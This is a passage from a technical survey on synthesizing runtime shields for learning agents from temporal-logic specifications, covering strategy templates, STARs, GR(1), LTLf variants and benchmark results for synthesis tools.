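| Safety | O(m) |
| Büchi or co-Büchi (eventually stay in a target set) | O(n · m) |
| Parity with highest priority d | n^(d + O(1)) |

By these bounds, computing a permissive shield therefore requires no more computation than computing a single strategy. However, the parity algorithm inherits the exponential worst case of Zielonka's algorithm rather than the quasi-polynomial bounds of 2017.

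### What templates leave out

Templates exclude some winning strategies. Suppose a robot must reach A infinitely often. From a hub, it can walk to A or take a lift, whose operator may deliver it to A or return it to the hub. The robot wins if it takes the lift and walks after any trip that returns it to the hub. But if the operator always delivers it to A, the robot never walks. The template's live group "walk to A" requires the robot to walk infinitely often, so the template excludes this strategy.

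A template can exclude even some memoryless winning strategies, so it need not be permissive in the sense of Bernet and colleagues. Suppose a robot can stay at a charger with priority 0 or visit A, which has priority 2, and return. Every play wins, including staying at the charger forever, but the algorithm looks for the highest even priority and requires the robot to visit A infinitely often. The counters would allow permanent charging, whereas the template allows waits of any finite length between visits to A, and neither method covers everything the other does.

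The omission matters when a designer adds objectives. If a new objective allows the robot to visit A only finitely often, the move from the charger to A becomes co-live while the old template still requires it infinitely often. The algorithm responds to this conflict by requiring the robot to leave the charger for good, and then finds no winning position, even though the robot could satisfy both objectives by charging forever.

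Anand and colleagues accept this incompleteness because deciding the winner for a conjunction of just two parity objectives is NP-complete. Their method takes O(k · n^(2d+3)) time for k objectives with priorities up to 2d + 1, so the bound grows only linearly with the number of objectives. The complete method generalizes Zielonka's algorithm, and the exponent in its time bound grows with the sum of the priorities in all objectives.

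In experiments on more than 1,400 games adapted from the synthesis competition, the tool PeSTel found the full winning region whenever it finished within the ten-second limit. When all objectives were given at once, it was faster than the complete solver in 90% of instances but slower on average. When objectives were added one at a time, PeSTel averaged 91 milliseconds and the complete solver 208, because PeSTel could reuse earlier templates. Most of the added objectives were random, so the absence of failures is weaker evidence about objectives that a designer chose to conflict.

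### How STARs turn a template into a shield

A template does not determine when to intervene. A robot that has ignored A for a million moves has not yet violated any live group. STARs, short for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields, resolve this by gradually changing the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. Anand and colleagues presented the final version at the AAMAS conference in 2026. The shield needs the agent's probability for each action, the template and two parameters, an enforcement strength γ and a threshold θ. At each step it does the following:

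1. Set the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. For a co-live action, subtract γ times the number of times the agent has already taken it.
3. For an action in a live group, add γ times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last used the group.
4. Rescale the results to sum to 1, remove every action whose probability is at most θ, and rescale again.

Suppose the robot is beside A and its policy goes to A with probability 0.1 and to one other cell with probability 0.9. Let γ be 0.1 and θ be 0.05. After one visit without going to A, the shield raises the probability of going there to 18%, after five visits to 40%, and after ten to 55%. After 170 such visits, the probability of the other move falls to θ and the shield removes that move. The robot will rarely make that many visits without going to A, since the chance that it does not go there on eleven consecutive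 visits is 0.5%, compared with 31% without the shield.

For templates without co-live edges, Anand and colleagues prove that no live group's counter exceeds the larger of 1 and (1/θ − 1)/γ, which is 190 here. The threshold therefore imposes a deadline again, measured in visits instead of moves. But the shield keeps these counters only at run time, so the 18 live groups of the fenced floor need 18 stored numbers. Adding the counters to the game before solving it would multiply the number of positions by about 10^41.

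Most of the computation happens before deployment. If the shield must work against an adversary, computing the template takes n^(d + O(1)) time. If the environment is random and satisfaction with probability 1 is enough, the bound is (n · d)^(d + O(1)). The researchers report no running time per step, but each adjustment involves only the actions available in the current state and a few counters.

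An operator can change γ while the agent runs, for example raising it when the battery is low and the robot must reach a charger soon. The method assumes that the agent gives every action some probability. If a policy chooses an unsafe action with certainty, removing that action leaves no probability to rescale, so the designer must first give the other actions a small probability.

### How much does the agent's behaviour change?

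Anand and colleagues prove that the interference can be made arbitrarily small over any fixed period. For every length and tolerance ε, some choice of γ and θ lowers the probability of each history of that length by less than ε, provided the history can still be extended to satisfy the objective. Reducing the interference increases the delay. With θ = 0.05, reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the limit on ignored visits from 190 to 19,000.

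Their bound on the average interference over an infinite run applies only to templates made up of live groups, because unsafe and co-live edges may force the agent to permanently give up actions it prefers. Preserving the agent's long-run average reward also requires the whole model to be a region in which the agent can keep satisfying the objective and return to its rewarding states. For example, if a robot had to pass through a one-way door to reach A, no choice of γ could recover the rewards it left behind.

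Experiments tested this trade-off on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. The agent had learned to maximize its average reward, and the shield also made it visit a goal region. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. Stronger enforcement led to more frequent visits and lower rewards, and the effect was steeper in the 189 grids where the rewards lay far from the goal. For a similar reward, the shielded agent visited the goal much more often than an agent whose policy had only been made more random.

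To test larger models, the researchers used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents make soups together. The shield required the agents to keep making soups that met additional recipe requirements. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and the largest was about the size of the warehouse model with two people. Synthesis at that scale took about an hour with a Python prototype on a 32-core machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The researchers built each graph by listing every state, and they expect that grouping similar states would reduce the time.

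The lunar lander experiment measured the effect of enforcing liveness as well as safety, using a baseline policy that did not aim for the pad. One shield kept the lander within the simulated area and prevented it from landing off the pad, while the STARs shield also steered it towards the pad.

| Policy | Landed on the pad (200 runs) | Average steps to a successful landing |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
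| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The remaining 13% are consistent with the correctness theorem, because its assumptions do not hold here. The lander has eight continuous state variables, but the shield's model is a 60 by 60 grid of positions in which each action moves the lander exactly one cell. Anand and colleagues state that they cannot compute a provably correct shield for this environment. They also could not compare STARs with the closest existing liveness shield, developed by Avni and others in 2019, because its software is not public.

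## Which restricted specifications avoid the doubly exponential cost?

The doubly exponential bound applies to synthesis from arbitrary LTL formulas. A designer can avoid it by choosing a specification language whose formulas translate directly into small automata or simple games. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2005), Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar proposed such a language, GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), for tasks with recurring goals.

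### The form of a GR(1) specification

A GR(1) specification has two sides, assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must provide. Each side consists of a condition on the first moment, safety rules that relate one moment to the next, and recurring conditions. The recurring conditions form an implication:

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₖ)

Each assumption aᵢ and goal gⱼ describes a single moment, so it contains no temporal operators. If all m assumptions hold infinitely often, all k goals must too.

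The warehouse task fits this form. Suppose stations A and B are in two corners of the floor, and in each round the person moves first and the robot responds.

| | Person (assumptions) | Robot (guarantees) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | any cell | at least two steps from the person |
| Safety | moves at most one cell per round | moves at most one cell per round and never shares a cell with the person |
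| Recurring | visits the corner diagonally opposite A; visits the corner diagonally opposite B | visits A; visits B |

The recurring assumptions have to be this strong. If the designer assumes only that the person leaves A infinitely often, the person can alternate between A and the next cell forever. The robot can then never enter A safely, because the person is either there or can step back in. But when the person is in the opposite corner, the robot is closer to A and can get there while the person is still at least two steps away.

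The safety rules also need a careful definition. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in a longer paper with the same title as the original, give an example with two signals. The environment must keep x on and make x and y equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and turn y off infinitely often, which is impossible while x stays on. If the guarantees only had to hold when all the assumptions do, the system could win by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks the system's safety rule but stops the environment from meeting its recurring assumption. GR(1) therefore requires the system to obey its safety rules as long as the environment has obeyed its own. The example then has no solution, so the designer can spot the mistake. In a shield, the looser definition could permit a collision that prevents the person from meeting an assumption later.

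### Three nested loops

The algorithm works on sets of states. Let C(S) be the set of states from which the system can ensure that the next state is in S, whatever the environment does. The system's winning region is

νZ. ⋀ⱼ μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. ( (gⱼ ∧ C(Z)) ∨ C(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ C(X)) )

Here ν stands for the largest set that satisfies the equation, which the algorithm finds by starting with a large set and shrinking it. The symbol μ stands for the smallest such set, which it finds by starting with the empty set and adding to it. For goal A in the warehouse, the three loops do the following:

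- The *inner loop* (X) finds states where the robot can either make progress towards A or wait while some assumption fails, for instance because the person stays away from the corner opposite A.
- The *middle loop* (Y) begins with states where the robot is at A and works backwards. It eventually includes every safe state with the person in the opposite corner. The inner loop then adds all the other safe states, since the robot can wait there until the person reaches that corner.
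- The *outer loop* (Z) removes states from which the robot cannot reach one of the goals and still be able to continue to the next.

The robot wins from 9,540 of the 10,000 combinations of cells, those where it is at least two steps from the person. The controller only needs to remember which goal comes next. If the person stops visiting a corner, the controller may wait forever and still satisfy the specification.

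Three nested loops over N states suggest a cubic bound. Bloem and colleagues reduce it to m · k · N² symbolic steps, each of which applies C to a whole set of states at once, by starting each loop from earlier results instead of from scratch. They say earlier papers, including the original one, stated a higher bound because of an inaccurate analysis.

With two assumptions, two goals and 10,000 states, the warehouse bound is 400 million symbolic steps. The actual number should be in the thousands, because no two cells are more than 18 moves apart and each of the two inner loops settles after about 20 rounds. An algorithm that handles states individually takes time proportional to m · k · N · T, where T is the number of transitions. The warehouse has at most 211,600 transitions, which gives about 8.5 billion elementary steps. This is close to the 7.36 billion for the classical Büchi algorithm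 on the product with an unrestricted person.

Reusing earlier results takes more memory. *Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis* (2017) points out that the faster method stores many binary decision diagrams at the same time, so reordering their variables takes a lot of computation. The paper instead splits a game with k goals into k + 1 smaller games, provided that exactly one state satisfies each goal. The warehouse doesn't meet this condition, because the person can be in different cells while "the robot is at A" is true, so more than one state satisfies that goal.

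### The remaining exponential

N counts the possible assignments to all variables, so each additional Boolean variable doubles N and quadruples the bound. GR(1) synthesis therefore takes time exponential in the length of the specification, compared with doubly exponential time for full LTL. If a tool stores each cell number in eight bits, N is 65,536 instead of 10,000, and the bound rises to 17 billion steps.

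A requirement such as "answer every request" also adds variables. Its formula, G(r → F a), is not in GR(1) form, but Bloem and colleagues rewrite it to require that, infinitely often, no past request is still waiting for an answer. One extra bit per requirement records whether a request is waiting, so ten such requirements multiply N² by about a million.

### Winning by making an assumption fail

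A system can also satisfy a GR(1) specification by preventing the environment from meeting its recurring assumptions. Suppose the designer adds the natural assumption that the person never steps into the robot's cell. The robot can then park in the corner opposite A and keep the person out forever. This makes the recurring assumption fail, so the robot satisfies the specification without visiting any station again. A shield built from this specification would let the agent do the same.

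In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications and found this flaw to be common. Their tool identifies a minimal set of assumptions that the system can defeat. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) instead searches for strategies that always leave the environment able to meet its assumptions. The symbolic bound is still proportional to m · k · N², but the bound for an algorithm that handles states individually grows by a factor of N.

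### Repairing a shield whose assumptions fail

Once the environment breaks a safety assumption, a GR(1) guarantee no longer applies. The adaptive shield that Georgescu, Goodall and others presented in November 2025 responds by changing the specification at run time. A monitor compares each observed step with the assumptions. When a violation threatens safety, the agent pauses and a repair procedure starts:

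1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they permit the observed behaviour.
2. A GR(1) synthesizer checks whether the system can still provide all its guarantees.
3. If it can't, the synthesizer produces a strategy with which the environment defeats them. The learner uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees, and the check repeats.
4. The synthesizer computes the winning region of the repaired specification, which becomes the new shield.

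The first experiment used a simulated mine pump that must run when the water is high and must not run when there is methane. The designer assumed that high water and methane never coincide, but in the test environment they did. The repair dropped this assumption and required pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. The table gives the share of test episodes that complied with the repaired rules, averaged over ten training runs for the learning agents.

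| Controller | Compliant episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Agent with a fixed shield that lets it choose freely when the rules conflict | 0% | −747 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller synthesized from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |

The adaptive shield therefore achieved full compliance with slightly less reward than the fixed shield. The fixed controller also complied, but it did not account for costs such as electricity prices.

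The second experiment used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The designer assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test environment it fell by two units per step once 48 units remained. The agent ran out of oxygen in every test episode with the original shield and in none with the adaptive shield, which gave an average reward of 59. A shield designed for the faster rate from the start also prevented every failure, with an average reward of 76. The difference in reward is within the statistical uncertainty of five training runs.

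Both success rates are for safety rules. The Seaquest specification includes rescuing divers as a recurring goal, but the shield only keeps the agent in the winning region, and this does not force it to rescue anyone. The researchers also discuss a liveness goal for the mine pump, that high water always eventually recedes, which is achievable only if the methane infinitely often clears for two consecutive steps. Because this condition is a liveness assumption, the monitor can only warn the operator when the methane has not cleared for a long time.

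Every pass through the repair loop requires another synthesis. The Seaquest specification has 22 Boolean variables, so N is about 4.2 million. With four recurring assumptions and four recurring goals, the worst-case bound for one synthesis is 2.8 × 10^14 symbolic steps. The researchers consider GR(1) synthesis itself efficient but warn that the exchange between learner and synthesizer can become a bottleneck if specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

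The repair method can also give up more guarantees than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared bus and must grant nothing while the bus is locked. Its designer assumed that the bus is never locked. When this assumption is violated, the earlier method on which the adaptive shield builds deletes both the assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. The new method can instead weaken the assumption to "the bus is unlocked infinitely often", which preserves every guarantee. In all five case studies, it found repairs that kept all the original guarantees.

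### Reaching a target once, or one set repeatedly

Some tasks need only a simpler specification than GR(1). A reach-avoid task requires the system to reach a target and avoid certain states on the way. For example, ¬c U a requires a robot to reach A without a collision. An automaton with three states recognises this property, and one attractor computation solves the game in time linear in the number of edges. But the specification requires nothing after the robot has reached A.

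A deterministic Büchi objective can also express going back and forth between A and B forever, with the running time of the classical Büchi algorithm. That running time does not include translating an LTL formula into the automaton.

A designer can avoid the translation by drawing the automata by hand. GR(1) allows deterministic Büchi automata as assumptions and guarantees, using extra variables to store their current states. These variables count towards N, which means that many small automata can still produce a large game.

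### LTL on finite traces

A robot that delivers one parcel and then stops has a finite task. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) uses the operators of LTL but evaluates formulas on finite sequences. Its formulas translate into deterministic automata on finite words, which gives a reachability game where the system needs to reach an accepting state only once.

LTLf synthesis is no easier than LTL synthesis in the worst case. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) gives a doubly exponential upper bound on the size of the automaton, and *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) lists LTLf synthesis as 2EXPTIME-complete. The gate rule for parcel codes shows why finite traces don't help, since the controller needs just as much memory even though the rule's outcome is known after finitely many moments.

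In practice, a tool can minimize these automata efficiently. Hopcroft's algorithm finds the smallest equivalent automaton in time proportional to s · log s, where s is the number of states, while the same problem is NP-hard for deterministic Büchi automata. A tool can therefore shrink intermediate automata before combining them. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) states that LTLf synthesis is reaching the performance and scalability of model checking.

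LTLf cannot express the warehouse task. On a finite trace, G F a holds exactly when *a* holds at the last moment, because no later visit is possible. So G F a ∧ G F b would require the robot to finish at both stations at once.

The extension LTLf+ removes this limitation by applying LTLf formulas to the prefixes of an infinite trace. A formula can require a property of at least one prefix, every prefix, infinitely many prefixes, or all but finitely many. The warehouse task then requires that every prefix is free of collisions, infinitely many prefixes end with the robot at A, and infinitely many end with it at B. Each part has a two-state automaton, and a tool can minimize each automaton before combining them.

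LTLf+ can express everything that LTL can, and its synthesis problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete. Weinhuber and colleagues give the first translation from LTL to LTLf+. It rewrites the formula into a normal form, which may be exponentially longer, and then converts each part in linear time. The full translation from formula to automaton is still doubly exponential, so the benefit depends on how much minimization saves in practice.

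PPLTL+ also has the full expressive power of LTL, but its formulas describe prefixes using only operators that refer to the past. Its synthesis problem is EXPTIME-complete, one exponential lower than LTL's. The truth of a past formula depends only on the current input and on which of its subformulas held at the previous step. An automaton can therefore track the formula with one bit per subformula, so a formula of length n needs at most about 2^n states.

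Some properties become much longer in this language. The gate controller for codes of n bits needs 2^(2^n) memory states, so any past formula for its rule needs at least about 2^n subformulas, or about a million for 20-bit codes. A designer benefits only if the requirements are short when written about the past, such as "no request is still waiting".

| Language | What it can express | Worst-case cost |
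|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | One target, reached safely | Linear in the edges of the game |
| Deterministic Büchi automaton | Goals that recur | Edges times vertices |
| GR(1) | Recurring goals under recurring assumptions | m · k · N² symbolic steps, with N exponential in the number of variables |
| LTLf | Tasks that end | Doubly exponential |
| PPLTL+ | Everything in LTL, sometimes at much greater length | Exponential |
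| LTLf+ | Everything in LTL | Doubly exponential |

### How many practical requirements fit?

Bloem and colleagues argue that many practical specifications divide naturally into GR(1) assumptions and guarantees. Maoz and Ringert, in *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns* (2015), tested this view on the 55 patterns in the catalogue by Dwyer and others. They searched for a deterministic Büchi automaton for each pattern and found one for 52. None of these automata has more than eight states, so three extra Boolean variables are enough to encode each one. The computationally intensive translation has to run only once for each pattern, because Maoz and Ringert stored the results as templates that an engineer fills in with conditions such as "at the station".

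Their example is a Lego forklift that has to keep delivering cargo and stop at obstacles. An adversary could block it forever, so the engineers assume that obstacles stop it at most twice between stations. This pattern takes 101 characters in LTL, and its automaton has seven states. Together, the three patterns in the forklift specification add six variables, which multiply N by 64.

One of the translation tools produced incorrect automata for three of the 110 formulas (the 55 patterns and their negations). Maoz and Ringert found the errors by using a model checker to compare each template with its original formula.

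The three missing patterns are rare. Of the 555 requirements that Dwyer and others surveyed, one used the first pattern and none used the other two. The first is "after q, s precedes p", which the catalogue writes as G ¬q ∨ F(q ∧ (¬p W s)). If q always holds and s never does, this formula means that p eventually stops for good, a property that no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise. The difficulty may come from how the formula is written. If the rule should apply from the first q onwards, the safety formula ¬q W (q ∧ (¬p W s)) expresses it and fits into GR(1).

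These counts support the claim for individual requirements more than for whole specifications. Twenty patterns with three extra variables each would multiply N by 2^60, or about 10^18. Maoz and Ringert also caution that the catalogue comes from model checking and that synthesis specifications may differ. A synthesis specification needs assumptions that make its goals achievable, whereas someone checking a finished system can supply the system instead.

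GR(1) cannot express some plausible shield requirements. For example, it cannot combine "eventually stay out of the cold room for good" with "keep visiting A", because the first goal has no deterministic Büchi automaton. Maoz and Ringert mention an extension by Ehlers, generalized Rabin(1) synthesis, that accepts a larger class of automata.

GR(1) also cannot give each goal its own recurring assumption. Suppose the robot must keep visiting A if customers keep ordering at desk 1, and keep visiting B if they keep ordering at desk 2:

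(G F r₁ → G F a) ∧ (G F r₂ → G F b)

A single implication with both assumptions on the left is too weak, because the robot could ignore desk 1 once orders stop at desk 2. The designer can instead require the robot to answer every order, which fits into GR(1) with one extra bit per desk. This requirement is stricter than the original specification, which allows the robot to ignore any finite number of orders. If a blocked aisle makes one early order impossible to fulfil, the stricter specification has no solution, although the original may still have one.

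## Where do synthesis tools and shields run out of time or memory?

The best measurements of synthesis tools come from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition that started in 2014. In its LTL tracks, a tool receives a formula whose variables are divided into inputs and outputs. The tool only has to decide whether a controller exists in the realizability track. In the synthesis track, it must also produce the controller as a circuit, which the organizers verify with a model checker.

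### How many specifications can the tools solve?

*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) compares four tools on the 1,585 LTL benchmarks of SYNTCOMP 2025. Each tool had 30 minutes per benchmark, as in the competition.

| Tool | Decided realizability | Produced a state machine | Produced a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | – | 1,273 |
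| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

The SemML developers ran these experiments themselves. In the official 2025 competition, ltlsynt, from the Spot library, won the LTL tracks. New benchmarks triggered a crash in the version of SemML that competed, and the developers describe the crash as trivial to fix. Strix won every year from 2018 until it stopped participating in 2023.

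All four tools solved 924 of the benchmarks in under ten seconds, and 128 others went unsolved by any tool within 30 minutes. The tools' ranking therefore depends on the remaining third of the benchmarks.

*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez et al., 2022) reports that Strix solved 827 of just over 900 benchmarks in 2021, with a limit of one hour per benchmark. The best tool in the 2025 comparison solved 1,412 with half that time limit. The share of benchmarks solved by the best tool has hardly changed, at 93% in 2018, 90% in 2021 and 89% on the 2025 set, because the organizers generate larger instances when the existing ones are too easy for several tools. Between 2018 and 2021, the median formula length rose from 349 to 896 characters.

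More time would help little. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave ltlsynt ten minutes and 64 gigabytes of memory for each of 433 realizable benchmarks from the 2025 set. It solved 396, in 4.6 seconds on average. The slowest success took 302 seconds, so the last five minutes added almost no solved benchmarks. Of the 37 failures, 34 were timeouts and three were crashes, for example because the tool could not allocate enough memory.

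This pattern results from how the benchmarks grow. Many belong to families with a parameter, such as the number of clients of an arbiter. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the parameter by one often more than doubles the state space. Most families therefore have many easy instances, a few that are difficult but solvable, and many that are far too hard to solve. Doubling a tool's speed may let it solve only one more instance per family.

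### Which step takes the time?

Jacobs and colleagues divide the LTL tools into two classes. One class, which includes Strix and ltlsynt, builds a deterministic parity automaton and solves a parity game. The other uses bounded synthesis and solves safety games. Jacobs and colleagues identify the construction of the full parity automaton as the bottleneck for the first class.

The competition's parity-game track, where tools receive a finished automaton, supports this diagnosis. For the first edition in 2020, the organizers used Spot to translate LTL benchmarks into parity automata. They could translate only some of the formulas, and the resulting automata were small. Every tool solved every game. The fastest was a version of the solver Knor that represents the game with binary decision diagrams. Its solving time was 1.57 seconds, compared with 12.71 seconds for the version without them. Participants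 reported that reading the input and building an internal representation now took the most time.

In 2021 the track had 303 games from LTL formulas, of which Knor solved 276 and Strix 260. The selection favours the game solvers because a formula whose automaton is too large to build never becomes a game in this track. Such automata might also lead to games that are hard to solve.

Developers therefore put much of their effort into making the automata smaller. SemML and Strix split a formula into simple parts, build a small automaton for each, run these in parallel and convert the combined acceptance condition to parity. The conversion usually adds states to record which part is due next. For F a ∧ G F b ∧ F G c, these states would double the size of the automaton, but a translator can avoid them because the other two conditions cannot decide the outcome until *a* has occurred, and the first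 condition is satisfied from then on.

The cost of extraction shows up in the difference between deciding realizability and producing a circuit. SemML and Strix compute a winning strategy in both cases, so any benchmark they lose in between is lost while writing the strategy down. Strix loses 16 benchmarks this way, SemML 2.0 loses 37 and its predecessor lost 88. (The difference for ltlsynt is 106, but ltlsynt works differently and may not always need a full strategy to decide realizability.)

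Most of this work is meant to make the circuit small. SemML 2.0 searches for a state machine with as few states as possible by solving a series of satisfiability problems, then tries several ways of encoding its states as bits. In a fast mode that skips the satisfiability problems, it produced 1,392 circuits, compared with 1,375 in the normal mode. By the competition's scoring formula, the fast mode's circuits were on average about 2.6 times as large as the smallest known circuits, compared with 1.5 times for the normal mode.

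A shield can avoid much of this computation. SemML's game solver returns a set of correct moves for each position, and the later stages reduce the set to one. A shield would keep the whole set, although it may need more memory at run time than a minimized circuit.

In bounded synthesis, the size of the limit matters more than the size of the automaton. Acacia-Bonsai, a bounded synthesis tool, solved 667 benchmarks from the 2021 set in about a minute each. A limit of 2 was enough for 546 of them, another 106 needed at most 5, and none needed more than 8. In a shield, limits this small would force the agent to make progress almost immediately.

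The two classes also fail on different formulas. In 2021, parity-based tools together solved 842 benchmarks and bounded-synthesis tools 761. The formulas that no parity-based tool solved had a median length of 3,282 characters and a median of ten inputs, compared with 786 characters and four inputs for those that at least one solved. The formulas that bounded-synthesis tools failed to solve had more deeply nested temporal operators.

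### Building only part of the game

Strix and SemML do not finish the automaton before they start to solve the game. They build it on the fly, because a player may be able to win within a small part of it. SemML repeats three steps:

1. Explore successors until the partial game is closed. Every position where the environment moves must have all its successors, and every position where the controller moves must have at least one.
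2. Solve the partial game, counting unexplored positions as losses for the player whose win the tool is trying to prove.
3. If this does not settle the winner, go back to positions where the first choice may have been wrong, add the next-best successor, and continue.

The tool alternates between looking for a win for the controller and one for the environment. In the worst case, it explores the whole game.

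For example, if the controller sets *a*, it can satisfy the formula ¬a ∨ G F(a ∧ X b) by making *a* false at the first step. The tool then never needs the states that track the recurring goal, G F(a ∧ X b). It can detect this because the direct translation labels each state with the formulas that remain to be satisfied.

Because automaton construction and game solving alternate, splitting the running time between them is no longer very informative. A better choice of what to explore makes the automaton smaller and the game easier to solve.

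On-the-fly exploration is less useful to a shield than to a controller. Proving that the robot can win may require finding only one good move at each of its positions, which is enough for a controller. But if the agent chooses a different move that leads into the unexplored part of the game, a shield has to block it or explore further. A shield that permits as much as possible needs the whole winning region, or a large part of it.

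### What does machine-learned guidance add?

The order of exploration determines how much of the automaton a tool has to build. Strix ranks states by a simple score, roughly the share of truth assignments that satisfy the state's formula when its temporal structure is ignored. SemML instead uses small machine-learned models that compare two possible moves and estimate which is more likely to lead to an easy win. A wrong estimate slows synthesis but cannot produce an incorrect controller, because the game solver still has to prove the win.

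The developers trained the models in SemML's first version on 1,000 artificial formulas whose automata had at most 500 states. Each model consists of 15 decision trees of depth 2. Larger models predicted the better move more accurately, but they took so long to evaluate that SemML solved fewer benchmarks.

Křetínský and colleagues also tested SemML with Strix's score in place of the learned guidance, to separate the effect of the models from that of other improvements. The table gives the number of realizability problems solved within 30 minutes and 60 gigabytes of memory.

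| Benchmarks | Strix | SemML with Strix's score | SemML with learned guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTCOMP 2024 (1,111 formulas) | 978 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Large artificial formulas (200) | 30 | 67 | 83 |

On the competition set, SemML solved one more benchmark with learning than without it. Among instances that took more than 30 seconds, learning made SemML about 1.2 times as fast on realizable formulas but slower on unrealizable ones. The advantage was clearer on the artificial formulas, which resemble the training data.

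Conventional engineering contributed more. In one benchmark, Strix built a game with over 19 million states, while SemML needed about 60,000 because it merges states with the same moves and priorities. Křetínský and colleagues credit version 2.0's 51 additional realizability results to both its new guidance and its many other changes. They also report that a better variable order for the decision diagrams was a key factor in solving an entire family of multiplexer specifications.

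### An arbiter with a growing number of clients

Arbiters are among the most common scaling benchmarks. An arbiter decides which of several clients may use a shared resource. One well-known example manages access to the AMBA bus, which connects components on a chip. In two families of AMBA specifications, the first version of SemML solved at least two more instances than Strix, which SemML's developers consider a major improvement. Solving even two more instances can be hard because each additional client can add a lot of work, as a simplified arbiter shows.

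Suppose an arbiter has n clients that can send requests at any time. It may serve only one client at a time and must eventually answer every request, so each client contributes a formula G(rᵢ → F gᵢ). A simple controller serves the clients in turn, whether or not they have sent a request, and needs n states.

The general method takes much more computation. With n clients, a deterministic automaton needs at least 2^n states to track which requests are open. In GR(1), each client needs three Boolean variables, for its request, its grant and whether it is waiting, so there are N = 2^(3n) assignments. With n goals and no recurring assumptions, the bound is n · N² symbolic steps.

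| Clients | States of the simple controller | States of the automaton (at least) | Assignments in GR(1) | GR(1) bound in symbolic steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 67 million |
| 8 | 8 | 256 | 16.8 million | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| 16 | 16 | 65,536 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 7.9 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^59 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and the last column greatly overstates the work. For each goal, the GR(1) algorithm starts with the states where that goal's client is not waiting. One step backwards adds every other state, because the arbiter can always serve that client next. The loops therefore finish after a few steps per goal, and the total number of steps grows only linearly with n.

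The sets of states in these steps are still enormous, but decision diagrams can store them compactly. If the variable order keeps each client's three variables together, the diagrams for the arbiter's rules also grow linearly with n. With a bad order, they can grow exponentially, and the tool may run out of memory after only a few steps.

An explicit tool, which lists automaton states one by one, cannot avoid the problem this way. On-the-fly exploration does not help either, because the environment can produce almost every set of open requests even against the simple controller. Křetínský and colleagues observe the same about many of the competition's arbiters, where a tool has to explore nearly the entire state space and any time spent guiding the search is wasted.

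### Guessing a controller and checking it

The simple arbiter also suggests a different approach, guessing a controller and then checking it. Model checking does not require a deterministic automaton, so when the guess is good, the tool can skip building one, which is the most computationally demanding step.

Large language models can make such guesses. Egolf and colleagues gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of the 433 realizable benchmarks. It solved 229 when it wrote the controller in a model checker's input language and 150 when it had to write a circuit, compared with 396 for ltlsynt. Schmitt and others combine large reasoning models with feedback from formal verification tools, so that the resulting circuits provably satisfy their specifications.

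The doubly exponential lower bound still applies, since some specifications have only enormous controllers and others have none. To prove that no controller exists, a tool has to find a winning strategy for the environment, because an unsuccessful search for a controller is not proof.

Checking a controller can also become the bottleneck. Egolf and colleagues ran a model checker on the 396 controllers from ltlsynt, and it failed to finish within ten minutes on 42 of them. It also timed out on 41 of GPT-5's candidates, even when they reran it with a new ten-minute limit.

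The shield by Rodríguez and colleagues that follows a single controller takes that controller from an existing LTL synthesis tool, such as Strix. Faster synthesis tools therefore make this kind of shield faster to build, and a verified controller from a language model could be used instead. A permissive shield also requires computing which other moves are compatible with winning.

### What sizes have shields handled?

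Published shields mostly start from short specifications and a separate model of the environment. The following computations have published sizes and times.

| Study | Requirement | Size of the model or game | Synthesis time | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Avoid a moving opponent | 15 by 9 grid | 0.6 s | Safety |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Avoid walls and bombs | 9 by 9 grid | 2 s | Safety |
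| Alshiekh and colleagues | Keep a water tank from overflowing or running dry | 602 states | Under 1 s | Safety |
| Wen and colleagues | Avoid another robot | 19,440 positions | 300 s | Safety |
| Anand and colleagues | Keep making soups that meet extra recipe requirements | 68,000 to 2.2 million states | About an hour for the largest | Progress |

The times are not directly comparable because the researchers used different machines and programs. The 300 seconds for Wen and colleagues' robot is a rate of 65 positions per second. Safety games can be solved in linear time, and a well-optimized program could solve one of this size in well under a second. Much of the time these prototypes take is therefore probably due to their implementation rather than the difficulty of the game.

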